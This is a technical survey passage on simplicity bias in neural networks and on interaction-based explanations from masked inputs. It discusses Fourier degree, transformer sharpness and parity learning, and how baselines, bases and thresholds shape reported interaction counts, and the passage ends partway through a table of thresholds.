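A network's training data may leave out whole regions of the input space, and many functions then fit the data equally well. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, asked which of them a network learns. In their example, the target is the majority vote of three bits, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, and the data never contain x₁ = x₂ = −1. Since (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on all the training data, any multiple of it can be added without changing the fit. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the degree-three term and leaves

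(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

Networks tend to learn this function. On the missing inputs, it outputs 1 when x₃ = 1, even though two of the three votes are −1.

More generally, Abbe and colleagues compare solutions by summing the squared Fourier coefficients at each degree. Training favours the solution with the smallest sum at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on down. They prove this for models that train only the last layer on random features and for two kinds of linear network, and they find the same tendency in experiments with transformers. Very large learning rates can leave larger sums at high degrees, and the tendency can weaken when the target depends on many bits or when a transformer reads its input in only one direction.

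Of these results, this one comes closest to the conditions under which researchers measure interactions, because a masked input is often unlike anything in the training data. Suppose x₁ equals 1 throughout training and the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. The lowest-degree fit is x₂ + x₃x₄, so changing x₁ later would not affect the output of a network that learned this fit. If networks treat mask tokens and grey patches similarly, some of the simplicity measured on masked inputs comes from how the networks extrapolate rather than from the task they learned. These experiments used bits, so this is still a guess for text and images.

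### Sharp minima in transformers

The transformer architecture, which most large language models use, also favours low-degree functions. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) use average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. It equals the sum, over all Fourier terms, of each term's degree times its squared coefficient. The parity of n bits has average sensitivity n, the majority vote has about √n, and a function that copies the first bit has 1.

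Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions, takes a weighted average, so a single bit in an input of length n usually changes the result by only about 1/n when n is large. To react to every bit, the network has to magnify these small differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which rescales the values at each position to a standard spread. Hahn and Rofin prove that such magnification is fragile. Moving the parameters in a random direction, however slightly, changes the output on very long inputs by a mean square of at least about the average sensitivity divided by 2n, or divided by n if the output is always +1 or −1, as it is for parity. For parity, this bound approaches 1. Networks that compute sensitive functions therefore sit in sharp minima, where small parameter changes raise the training loss steeply. Hahn and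 Rofin argue that such minima are hard for training to find.

In one experiment, transformers were trained on four functions, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits and ten initialisations for each function and length. The minima they reached for parity grew steadily sharper with input length. For the majority vote, the mean and the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In another experiment, transformers were trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs of a random ten-bit function. The functions they extrapolated from these inputs were less sensitive than the original functions, and new transformers trained on the extrapolated functions reached flatter minima.

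This theory is too weak to explain the low order of the measured interactions. A yes-or-no function of 1,000 bits with no term above degree ten has an average sensitivity of at most 10, so the bound on sharpness is at most 0.01. The theorem can help explain a bias against functions of degree 500, but it hardly distinguishes degree two from degree ten. It also applies in the limit of long inputs, to transformers that read in both directions, and it describes the shape of the loss, not the course of training.

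### Noise and dropout

Noisy inputs also weaken high-degree terms more than low-degree ones, whatever the architecture. If each input bit flips with probability p before the network sees it, the average of a degree-k term shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2p)^k. With 10% of bits flipped, a degree-one term keeps 80% of its effect, a degree-four term 41% and a degree-eight term 17%.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on inputs with such flips and tested them on clean ones. The transformers often recovered a parity of four bits out of 20, because shrinking a function's only term does not change the function's sign. They usually failed on random functions of a few bits, where shrinking can make low-degree terms outweigh high-degree ones. Their accuracy on noisy inputs was still close to the best possible, because the best predictor for those inputs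 was usually simpler than the true function.

Dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero on each pass, has a related effect. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich et al., 2020) argues that it works against interactions, and more strongly at higher orders. If dropout removes each input with probability p, a product of k inputs remains intact with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, this probability is 50% for a single input, 25% for a pair and 3% for a set of five, so a five-way term contributes to few training steps. The calculation applies less directly to dropout inside the network, where one hidden unit may already combine many inputs.

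### High-degree functions that networks do learn

Networks can still learn high-degree functions. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that various standard networks learn the parity of k hidden bits out of n in roughly n^O(k) training steps. The error stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. While it is flat, the relevant bits slowly gain an advantage in the gradient, but this progress is not visible in the error.

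Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, ran over 50,000 training runs on parities of half the bits in the input, comparing small transformers with plain fully connected networks. Both learned a parity of 8 out of 16 bits from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible inputs. With ten times as much data, the fully connected networks reached 11 out of 22. The transformers got worse with more data unless they also trained for longer, as the results for 9 out of 18 bits show:

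| Training examples | 10,000 steps: train / test accuracy | Steps scaled to data: train / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.993 / 0.537 | 0.817 / 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.889 / 0.757 | 0.867 / 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 0.594 / 0.549 | 0.792 / 0.610 |
| 80,000 | 0.506 / 0.501 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| 240,000 | – | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer could not fit its training data, but with 100,000 steps it learned the parity perfectly. The shorter run therefore failed because optimisation was too slow, not because the network could not represent the parity. The two architectures also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so Paren does not use the comparison to judge which is better.

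Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A more complicated rule takes longer to describe, so it is preferred only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the added length. More complicated rules start to meet this condition as the data grow. If this is right, the preference for simple functions depends on the size of the data set as well as on the network.

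Supplying intermediate steps changes the problem more. A model can compute the parity of many bits by combining the running parity with one new bit at a time, and each step has degree two. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the running parities, and its sharpness stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn parities through such steps, both by imitating worked examples and by reinforcement learning.

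*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn a hidden parity with the written steps supplied and then learn to give the answer without them. The final network computes a high-degree function in a single pass, even though direct training on the answers would have struggled to find it. A trained network can therefore compute functions of higher degree than direct training can reach.

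### Low degree without few terms

Sparsity needs a separate argument, since a function of degree two on 1,000 units can still have 499,500 pair terms. The preference for low degree can also work against sparsity. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, the functions 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ fit equally well and both have degree one. Abbe and colleagues' rule selects x₁ + x₂, because its squared coefficients sum to 2 instead of 4. A network following the rule would spread an effect over every unit that carries the same information, and several words in a film review might do so.

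In Paren's experiments, the networks learned a function that was sparse but not low-degree: a single term of degree eight. A polynomial of degree six or less could almost certainly have fit the 8,000 labels exactly, since such polynomials on 16 bits have 14,893 coefficients. Networks therefore sometimes learn one high-degree term rather than thousands of lower-degree ones. This does not contradict Abbe and colleagues' theorems, which concern data with whole combinations of bits missing, not a random sample of all inputs.

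Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, treated the number of Fourier terms and their degree as separate factors. They constructed a transformer for any function with ω Fourier terms, all of degree D, and showed that its sharpness grows at most in proportion to ωD³. They also trained small transformers on 20-bit functions with 1 to 20 terms and degrees from 1 to 5, using 8,192 examples each. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree, and more steeply for functions with more terms.

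Their guarantee is weaker than their experimental results. It assumes that training finds a solution at least as flat as the one they construct, with weights at least as small, which held in the cases they checked. For ten terms of degree two on 20 bits, the fully proved version requires about two billion examples, though only about a million different inputs exist. Replacing one part of the bound with a measured estimate reduces the requirement to 8,192 examples.

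The staircase theorems assume that the target has few terms because it depends on only a small number of bits, and they concern whether a network can find those bits. If sentiment in a review depends on a few phrases, a network that learns the task well will be sparse for that reason, and the theory helps explain how it could learn those phrases efficiently.

### Whole data sets and masked inputs

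Other research on simplicity bias uses measures that resemble degree but can differ from it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses frequency, which is how rapidly an output changes as continuous inputs vary. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fits polynomials to the output along paths between inputs and uses their degree. The function sin(100z), where z is the brightness of one pixel, has a high frequency but involves only one unit, so its interactions cannot exceed order one. The product of ten brightness values changes slowly, but with a baseline of zero it is a single AND interaction of order ten. A preference for low frequencies in image networks is therefore not evidence that their interactions have low order.

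Even results about Boolean degree transfer only partly to masked states, because they describe a function over all its inputs, whereas interactions describe one input and its masked versions. A strict cap on degree does transfer if the baseline is also a bit value. Each bit is then a linear function of whether its unit is visible, so if the function has no term above degree k, no input has an interaction among more than k units.

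A mere tendency towards low degree gives no such guarantee. Suppose a network usually outputs x₁₆, but adds the product x₁₁x₁₂x₁₃x₁₄x₁₅ whenever the first ten bits are all +1. Over all inputs, the product accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. But if the first ten bits of an input are all +1, and masking can flip only x₁₁ to x₁₅ while the other bits stay fixed as context, the value function is a constant plus a pure degree-five term.

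Text is even further from the theory's assumptions. Each word can take tens of thousands of values instead of two, sentences are far from uniformly random, and a mask token may never have appeared in training.

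## Exhaustive counts on inputs of about ten units

Theorems about rows of bits cannot settle how a language model treats a sentence full of mask tokens, but with about ten input units, researchers can run the model on every masked state and check its outputs. An August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues covers 15 networks and about five million masked outputs, and found that 100 AND and OR terms reproduce almost all the variation in the outputs for an input. The meaning of that result depends on how the researchers find the terms.

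### From masked outputs to a list of terms

The procedure comes from Li and Zhang's 2023 technical note, and researchers still use it, for example in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026). It has five steps:

1. The researchers choose about ten units and leave the rest of the input visible. In the 2026 study, they pick words or phrases by hand, and for images they take the ten blocks with the strongest average activation in an early layer.
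2. They run the network on all 1,024 masked states and record the output v(T) for each set T of visible units.
3. They split each output into an AND part, v(T)/2 + γ_T, and an OR part, v(T)/2 − γ_T. Any value of γ_T will do, because it cancels when the two parts are added.
4. They apply the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second, which gives 1,023 effects of each kind.
5. Starting from zero, they adjust all the γ_T to make the total absolute effect as small as possible.

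Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give an example of why the split matters. Their function of five units adds 1 for each condition that holds: units 1, 2 and 3 are all visible; units 2 and 3 are both visible; units 3 and 4 are both visible; at least one of units 4 and 5 is visible. With both AND and OR terms, the list has four effects of size 1. With AND terms alone it has six, because the OR condition becomes one effect for unit 4, one for unit 5 and a negative one for the pair. The fifth step favours the shorter list because its effect sizes add up to 4 instead of 6.

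The researchers also let each output shift slightly during the search, to keep noise out of the high-order effects. Li and Zhang suggest limiting the shift to 5% of the gap between the fully visible and fully masked outputs. The limit in the 2026 study is 2% of the average gap.

The 2% allowance lets the search remove very large high-order effects. An order-ten AND effect adds and subtracts all 1,024 outputs, so shifting each output by 2% of the average gap can change the effect by up to 20 times that gap. These effects may well be noise, but they are missing from the final list partly because of the search procedure.

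### Early counts

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, started with small networks that classified short texts, handwritten digits, faces and tabular data. For most of these networks, 10 to 100 AND terms were enough to approximate the output. To shorten the list of terms, the researchers adjusted the baseline values within a narrow range to shrink the effects, and deleted terms one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal harmed the approximation least.

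Some of their evidence for accuracy is weak. On two tabular data sets, their method had an error of about 10^−11, compared with 51 to 131 for Shapley values. This comparison used the complete list of effects, so it only confirmed the matching identity. For shortened lists, they compared the sum of the effects they kept with the output on the unmasked input. Discarded effects that cancel on that one input can still change the output on masked inputs.

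A more convincing test used functions with known interactions. The researchers wrote the functions, trained two networks to imitate them, and compared the networks' largest AND effects with the true list. The overlap (the number of shared terms divided by the number that appear on at least one list) was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other. The formula can therefore recover a short list of interactions when one generates the data, but nobody has a true list to compare with for a photograph or a news sentence.

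Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, worried that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation". They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, counting every effect above 5% of the largest. This range is hard to interpret because their data sets had different numbers of input features. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, which allow 511 possible AND interactions. Their data on locating a device from wifi signals has seven features, which allow 127. A count of 20 would be 4% of the possible interactions for tic-tac-toe and 16% for the wifi data.

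### The 2026 study

Zhang and colleagues applied the AND–OR procedure to much larger networks:

| Networks | Inputs | Units | Masked outputs per input | Candidate terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 (image classifiers) | 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category | 10 image blocks | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Ten language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families | 100 sentences on topics such as trade, health and climate | 10 words or phrases | 1,024 | 2,048 |
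| PointNet (classifies three-dimensional objects) | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts, such as the seat and front wheel | 512 | 1,024 |

The candidate totals include two constants. The networks averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input, and the average did not change much with model size. The researchers conclude that sparsity is not a by-product of network size.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, published two months earlier by the same group, gives a higher range of 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. These counts depend on the threshold and the choice of units. One interaction in that paper joins the words "strong" and "spatial", which together add 0.87 to the log odds that a language model will continue with "variation".

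To test a short list of terms, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 with the largest absolute effects. They added a constant for each input so that the average prediction was right, but left the 100 effects unchanged. Over all masked states, R² was 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 between models. The typical error was therefore about 5% of the standard deviation of the outputs.

This figure describes a longer list than the list of salient interactions, which averaged 79 even for the network with the most. It also pools all the inputs for a model, so inputs whose outputs vary widely count for more. If the outputs for one input have 100 times the variance of those for another, a perfect fit to the first and no fit to the second would still give an R² of 0.99.

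### How far the fit is from chance

The researchers chose 100 terms from 2,048 candidates to fit 1,024 outputs, after a search that rewards short lists. Some of the fit could therefore come from selection alone, and fitting random numbers in the same way shows how much.

If the 1,024 outputs were independent draws from a normal distribution, their Fourier coefficients would be independent and normal too, and the largest 100 would carry about 43% of the variance. There are about twice as many AND and OR terms to choose from, so the best 100 could explain more. There are about 10^172 ways to choose 100 of them, and any one choice, with its effects refitted to the data, would explain about 10% of the variance on average. Summing the probabilities that each choice explains at least 70% shows that even the best would almost certainly explain less than that.

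An R² of 0.997 is far above either figure, so selection cannot explain it. The compression is more modest, at tenfold for the image and language models, where 100 effects and a constant replace 1,024 outputs, and fivefold for PointNet.

Comparison with random numbers is also a weak test, because almost any smooth function would pass it. In the earlier example, the output is e^(0.1m) when m of ten units are visible. All 1,023 AND effects are nonzero, all pairs have the same effect, and so do all triples. Yet keeping the ten single-unit effects, the 45 pairs and an evenly spread 45 of the 120 triples, and adding a constant, gives an R² of about 0.997. At a threshold of 2% of the full rise, only the ten single-unit effects are salient.

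The 2026 counts and fit are therefore compatible with either a network that responds to a few particular combinations of words or one that adds up evidence from single words on a slightly curved scale. A list of 100 terms can hold every individual unit and every pair with 45 terms left over, so a comparison with the best additive and pairwise models would be more informative than one with noise.

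### Results from other groups

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues come closer to such a comparison in *Learning to Understand* (2024). They ran every masked state for inputs of about 20 units and used plain AND terms, without an OR part or a tolerance. They explained ten inputs for each of three models: a sentiment classifier on film reviews of 17 to 19 words, a question-answering model on passages of 15 sentences, and a cancer classifier with 20 numerical features.

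They added terms in order of the number of units in each, first single units, then pairs, then triples, without searching for the largest effects. They broke ties at random and refitted all the effects by least squares each time. R² approached 1 with a few thousand terms. An 18-word review has 4,048 terms up to order four, counting the constant, which is about 1.5% of the 262,144 possible terms. A few thousand terms therefore include all the triples and many or all of the sets of four.

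This is better evidence of low order than the 2026 fit, because no penalty on total effect shaped the result. It is weaker evidence for a short list, because a few thousand terms are too many for a person to read. Choosing terms by effect instead of order might reduce the number. The pattern is also not limited to neural networks, since the cancer classifier was an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

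Qin, Wang and colleagues at Tongji University used the AND–OR procedure in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). They masked words in multiple-choice questions and found that the top 3% or 5% of terms closely matched a language model's outputs on the masked questions. Their example question has 13 words and therefore 16,384 candidate terms, so the top 3% is about 490 terms. This is a partial replication, because the method is the same and the corresponding author, Wen Shen, had earlier published with Zhang's group.

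### Several lists for one network

A close fit shows that a short list exists, but other lists may fit equally well. Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on BERT, an early language model, with the same film-review sentence and different starting values for γ. The two lists of the 100 largest interactions overlapped by only 21%. Ten units give 1,023 non-empty sets, so two random choices of 100 would overlap by about 10%.

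Chen and colleagues attribute this to separate local minima with similar totals, but that cannot be quite right, because the total absolute effect is a convex function of the γ values, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either the searches stopped before reaching the minimum, or many different lists give the same minimum total.

Ties are easy to construct. An AND over one unit is the same as an OR over that unit, so dividing its effect between the two leaves the total unchanged. In the two-word example with "never" and "fails", the two best mixtures each have three terms and a total of 6. Averaging them gives a third exact solution with the same total but four terms: 0.5 on "never", −0.5 on "fails", −1.5 on the OR and 3.5 on the AND. Minimising the total therefore does not always determine even the number of interactions.

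Li and Zhang always start from zero, which makes a result repeatable but not unique. Chen and colleagues instead look for interactions that several networks share, which adds a reason to prefer one list of interactions over another.

This ambiguity also makes a result from Qin and colleagues harder to interpret. They made trivial changes to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and compared the salient interactions among the words of the question. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of these interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size even when the model gave the same answer. When the answer changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% of interactions across the whole sample kept their sign and roughly their size. Some of this instability may come from the models, but some may come from the search, which can return different lists for nearly identical outputs. Repeating the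 extraction on an unchanged prompt with new starting values would show how much comes from the search.

### Untrained networks

The counts in the 2026 study all come from trained networks. If 100 terms fitted untrained networks equally well, the sparsity would reflect the architecture or the masking rather than what the networks had learned.

The nearest comparison is in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Before training, the image, text and three-dimensional object networks had mainly medium-order interactions, with less strength at low and high orders. Early in training, the medium- and high-order interactions faded and the low-order ones grew stronger. The researchers used the same AND–OR search throughout, so the search alone does not produce lists of mainly low-order interactions.

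The pattern in untrained networks resembles what random outputs would give. Ten units contain 210 sets of six, and for random outputs an order-six AND effect is typically eight times the size of a single output. Order six therefore has the largest total strength before any search for a sparse split, and the totals decrease toward lower and higher orders.

Ren and colleagues measured how interaction strength was distributed across orders, after rescaling it at each stage of training. Their measure doesn't show the number of salient terms or R², and an untrained network could still have a high R². Yang and Salman calculated that most of the size of a typical random ReLU network is in its lowest-degree Fourier terms. AND effects magnify any small high-degree components, so medium-order AND effects could dominate even where a few Fourier terms fit the outputs closely.

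Li and Zhang's 2023 experiments leave the same question open. They trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs and found that the interactions recurred less often across inputs and favoured a class less consistently. They were testing whether the interactions were meaningful, but a network that has memorised random labels might still have a short list of interactions for each input.

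## How the baseline and the choice of basis change the result

The number of salient interactions also depends on the basis and the baseline, which researchers choose before they run the network. The basis is the kind of term they count, and the baseline is what replaces masked units. Changing either one can turn a list of one term into a much longer list.

### One function in three bases

Three simple functions of d units show how far the counts can diverge:

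| Function of d units | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 if every unit is visible, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2^d − 1 | 2^d |
| OR: 1 if at least one unit is visible, otherwise 0 | 2^d − 1 | 1 | 2^d |
| Parity: +1 if the number of visible units is even, −1 if it is odd | 2^d | 2^d | 1 |

The counts include a constant where the function needs one. For ten units, the long lists have 1,023 or 1,024 terms.

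Trimming these lists does not always work. A ten-unit AND is a single term in the AND basis, but its Fourier coefficients are all equally large, so any 100 of them, not counting the constant, account for only about 10% of the variance.

Changing the basis adds relatively few terms when every term is low-order. An AND or OR over three units involves only the eight Fourier terms on those units, and a Fourier term over three units needs at most eight AND terms. So 100 terms, none above order three, become at most 800 in the other basis. For an input with 1,000 units, that is still very few compared with the 166 million possible triples. A function that is sparse and low-order in one basis is therefore roughly so in the other, but a function that is only known to be sparse may not stay sparse.

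The AND count can change even when the basis stays the same. Suppose one starts from the complete sentence and treats masking a word as the event that adds an effect. In the earlier example, masking "never" then has an effect of −4, masking "fails" has −3 and masking both adds 5. Starting from the masked sentence gave −1, −2 and 5. The four outputs are identical in both cases. In general, if y is 1 for a masked unit and 0 for a visible one, the AND of two visible units is

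(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) = 1 − y₁ − y₂ + y₁y₂,

and an AND over d visible units becomes 2^d terms in the same way. Fourier terms only change sign, a property that Kang and colleagues use in their algorithm.

Lists that combine AND and OR terms avoid this problem too. The OR formula reverses the roles of visible and masked inputs in the AND formula, so exchanging visible and masked inputs turns each AND term into an OR term and each OR term into an AND term, without changing the number of terms or their orders. This is a good reason to include OR terms, besides the shorter lists they allow.

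### Why errors grow with order

A trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so "noise" in this literature can mean variation that researchers regard as meaningless, such as a small change in an image's texture. AND effects magnify this noise as they magnify the entries of a random table. Zhou and colleagues show that if the errors are independent, the error variance of an order-k effect is 2^k times that of one output. If the error in each output has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a pair and 3.2 for a set of ten. Errors that similar masked states share would partly cancel.

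A Fourier coefficient for ten units averages all 1,024 outputs with plus and minus signs, so its error is only about 0.003 at every degree. Fourier coefficients are also smaller than AND effects, so a fair comparison measures each relative to its own error. A two-unit AND with an effect of 1 has Fourier coefficients of 0.25, about 80 times their error. The AND formula computes the same effect from only four outputs, and the result is five times its error. For a ten-unit AND, the coefficient is about a third of its error in either basis, so the Fourier basis helps mainly when the function is of low order.

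The Berkeley group changed basis for this reason. In 2024, Kang and colleagues designed masks that merge many AND effects into each measured sum. When most effects are zero, some sums contain a single large effect, which the algorithm identifies and subtracts from the other sums. For K nonzero effects at random positions among n units, it needs a number of masked outputs proportional to Kn, instead of 2^n. They also gave a version meant to tolerate noise, but abandoned the method a year later in *SPEX* because of amplified noise.

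They still allow AND effects in the final explanation, using the conversion

I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} F(T),

where the sum runs over S and every larger set that contains it. For "never", this gives −2 × (−0.75 + 1.25) = −1, as before. Converting all the estimated Fourier coefficients would bring back the original noise in full. The gain comes from setting the small ones to zero first, which is safe only if the true function has few of them.

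The Shanghai group instead keeps AND and OR terms and lets each output shift slightly during the search. In the group's study of the Go program KataGo, Zhou and colleagues capped the shifts at 0.38, which they describe as 1% of the average size of the strongest 1% of effects. The strongest unadjusted effects must therefore average about 38 in log odds, enough to multiply White's odds of winning by 3 × 10^16. Effects this large almost certainly cancel one another, so they cannot be read individually as contributions of groups of stones. KataGo's scores also flatten out once one colour is far ahead, so noise may not be the only cause of these large effects.

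### Changing what replaces a masked unit

A new baseline changes the network's outputs on masked inputs, and so changes the coefficients in every basis, whereas exchanging visible and masked only relabels the same outputs. Researchers use many baselines. Kang and colleagues describe their method with a mask token but replace words with the "unknown" token in their experiments on reviews and question answering. In the main text of their 2026 article, Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the fixed vectors that replace words and image blocks, and they report results for only one baseline per type of data.

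Other researchers set masked pixels to zero, replace them with their average over the data set or blur them. Another method fills the gap with values that are likely given the visible units and averages the outputs. This keeps inputs realistic, but it measures only the effect of information that the visible units don't already provide. In "Her acting never … to impress", a good model of English would probably fill the gap with "fails", so masking that word would hardly change the score.

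Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, compared several of these baselines on 20 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They masked random parts of each image and measured the total absolute AND effect in the result. They then subtracted the total for white noise and divided by the total for the complete image. Lower values mean that masking removed more effects and created fewer new ones:

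| | Zero | Mean | Blur | Likely values | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

No simple baseline did well on both digits and photographs. The mean was the best of the standard choices for digits and the worst for photographs. With the zero baseline, masked digits had larger total effects than complete ones, even after the subtraction. Ren and colleagues suggest that black or grey patches create new edges and shapes, while a blur leaves broad light and dark areas in place. The learned baseline did best on this measure, as expected, because it comes from a search that penalises AND effects.

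### Choosing a baseline that makes the list short

If masking a unit removes it completely, every AND term containing the unit should disappear. Incomplete removal leaves part of the unit's effect, which the formula assigns to additional terms. Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest salient AND effects.

Their example is the function (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), explained for the input x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. A baseline of 2 and 3 sets a factor to zero whenever its unit is masked, and the whole output becomes one AND effect. With a baseline of 1 and 1, there are three effects and a constant. The table below adds their Fourier coefficients, and a further baseline of 1 and 2:

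| Baseline (x_p, x_q) | AND list: constant, p, q, pair | Fourier list: constant, p, q, pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 2, −4, −3, 6 | 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1, −2, −2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Ren and colleagues prove that, for a product of such factors, m wrong baseline values can split one AND term into as many as 2^m. They justify choosing the baseline with the fewest terms by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. But the table shows that which baseline has the fewest terms depends on the basis. The baseline that gives a single AND term has four Fourier terms, while the one that gives a single Fourier term has three AND terms and a constant. A researcher who applied the same criterion to Fourier terms would therefore conclude that a different baseline represents absence.

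The baseline also affects the order of the effects. For example, the product of five values that all equal 1 is a single AND effect of order five when the baseline is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, which only half removes each value, the product becomes a constant and 31 effects of 1/32 each, so the order-five effect makes up only 3% of the total. Ren and colleagues included this function in their tests and found that wrong baselines generally replaced high-order effects with many low-order ones.

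In the Fourier basis, removing units only halfway makes the same function appear to have fewer terms and lower order. The 15 terms of degree one and two account for 48% of the variance with the zero baseline and 98% with the baseline of 0.5. A high-order function may therefore appear to have only a few low-order terms if the network can partly recover a masked word from its neighbours, or if a blurred patch still shows its main shape. Researchers who report low order should check how completely their masking removes a unit.

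#### Is the argument circular?

If a baseline is chosen to minimise the number of interactions, citing the low count as evidence of sparsity would be partly circular. A baseline equal to the input meets the criterion trivially, because masking then changes nothing and every effect is zero. Using one baseline for many different inputs largely prevents this, but Ren and colleagues also allow a separate baseline for each input. The criterion alone does not stop these baselines from copying their inputs. They did not do so in practice, since the searches started from zero or average values and mostly reached similar baselines.

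Ren and colleagues' tests on artificial functions show that their search for baseline values works, but not that its goal is the right one. For 100 such functions, the search found the correct baseline values for at least 98% of the units, whether it started from 0, 0.5 or 1. But they had defined the "correct" value as the one that leaves as few patterns active as possible, which is also what the search looks for.

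Another experiment started from adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a network. The learned baselines moved closer to the original images, with the distance falling from 2.33 to 0.43 for one digit network but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for the photograph network. This is weak evidence that the search finds a state of absence, because the original images still contain their objects.

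They searched for baselines by penalising low-order effects, which their theorem links to wrong baselines, because counting all salient effects took too much computation. On a small network trained on census data, this search weakened the low-order effects compared with a zero baseline. On a data set of credit records, it also reduced the number of salient effects. Using such baselines would make a later finding of few salient effects less convincing but a finding of low-order effects more convincing.

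The group's 2021 sparsity experiments are open to this objection because they adjusted the baseline within a narrow range to shrink the effects. Other experiments had no baseline to tune. Zhou and colleagues removed stones from a Go board, Kang and colleagues replaced words with a standard token, and another experiment moved the points of a motorbike part to the object's centre. All these studies found that a small share of the possible terms carried most of the effect, so baseline selection cannot explain sparsity in general. It may still explain part of a particular count, and recomputing the 2026 counts for language models under several fixed baselines would show how much.

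### Inputs unlike the training data

Masking can also produce inputs unlike those the network was trained on, such as a sentence full of unknown tokens or a photograph with grey squares. Outputs on such inputs may reveal more about how the network handles damaged inputs than about how it processes ordinary ones. A short list of interactions could then describe only how the network behaves under masking.

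Ren and colleagues reply that an input that looks strange to people does not necessarily produce abnormal features in a network, and that a natural-looking input may still leave information behind. They propose judging a baseline by the interactions it removes or creates. They also compared an ordinary image with white noise. The average absolute AND effect was 5.53 for the ordinary image and 0.23 for the noise, so looking strange is not enough to create strong interactions. But white noise is a poor substitute for a half-masked photograph because it has no sharp borders between intact and blank regions.

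Ren et al. (2024), who proved the sparsity theorem, give the more practical reply that real objects are often partly hidden and a well-trained network should cope with that. This is reasonable for photographs in which one object blocks another, but less convincing for text, where readers rarely see sentences with half the words missing.

KataGo provides direct evidence that unusual masked states can make a network look less sparse. When Zhou and colleagues corrected its scores for unbalanced boards, which are rare in its training games, the share of negligible effects rose from 80–85% to more than 90%, and the high-order effects became much weaker. However, they fitted the correction to shrink the total effect, so some of this change would be expected anyway.

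Masking could also make a network look sparser than it is. Suppose a network gives its usual output when at least eight of ten units are visible and a fixed default otherwise. Every AND effect below order eight is then zero, so at most 56 effects remain, whatever the network computes on nearly complete inputs. These would all be of order eight or higher, so lists of mainly low-order terms are evidence against this behavior. A network that scores words separately when much of a sentence is masked would be harder to detect, because it would produce the short, low-order lists that researchers report.

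The close fit in the 2026 study limits this possibility but does not exclude it. With ten units, only 56 of the 1,024 masked states have two or fewer units missing. If the R² of 0.997 held for a single input and all the remaining error fell on those 56 states, the typical error there would be about a quarter of the outputs' standard deviation, so the list would still describe lightly masked inputs fairly well. If all the error fell on the complete input instead, that prediction could be off by 1.75 standard deviations.

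These ten-unit experiments also alter relatively little of the input, since the rest stays visible. Studies of long inputs often mask about half of all the units, so the objection is stronger there. Researchers could test the objection by fitting a list to heavily masked inputs and measuring its error on inputs with only one or two units missing.

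## How thresholds and input units set the reported count

The count of salient interactions also depends on the threshold researchers use to separate salient from negligible effects, and on what they treat as one input unit. Both choices vary across papers in this field.

### Rules for calling an interaction salient

| Study | Used for | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, language models | counting | above 5% of the largest effect for that input |
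| Ren and colleagues, tabular network | counting | above 10% of the largest effect for that input |
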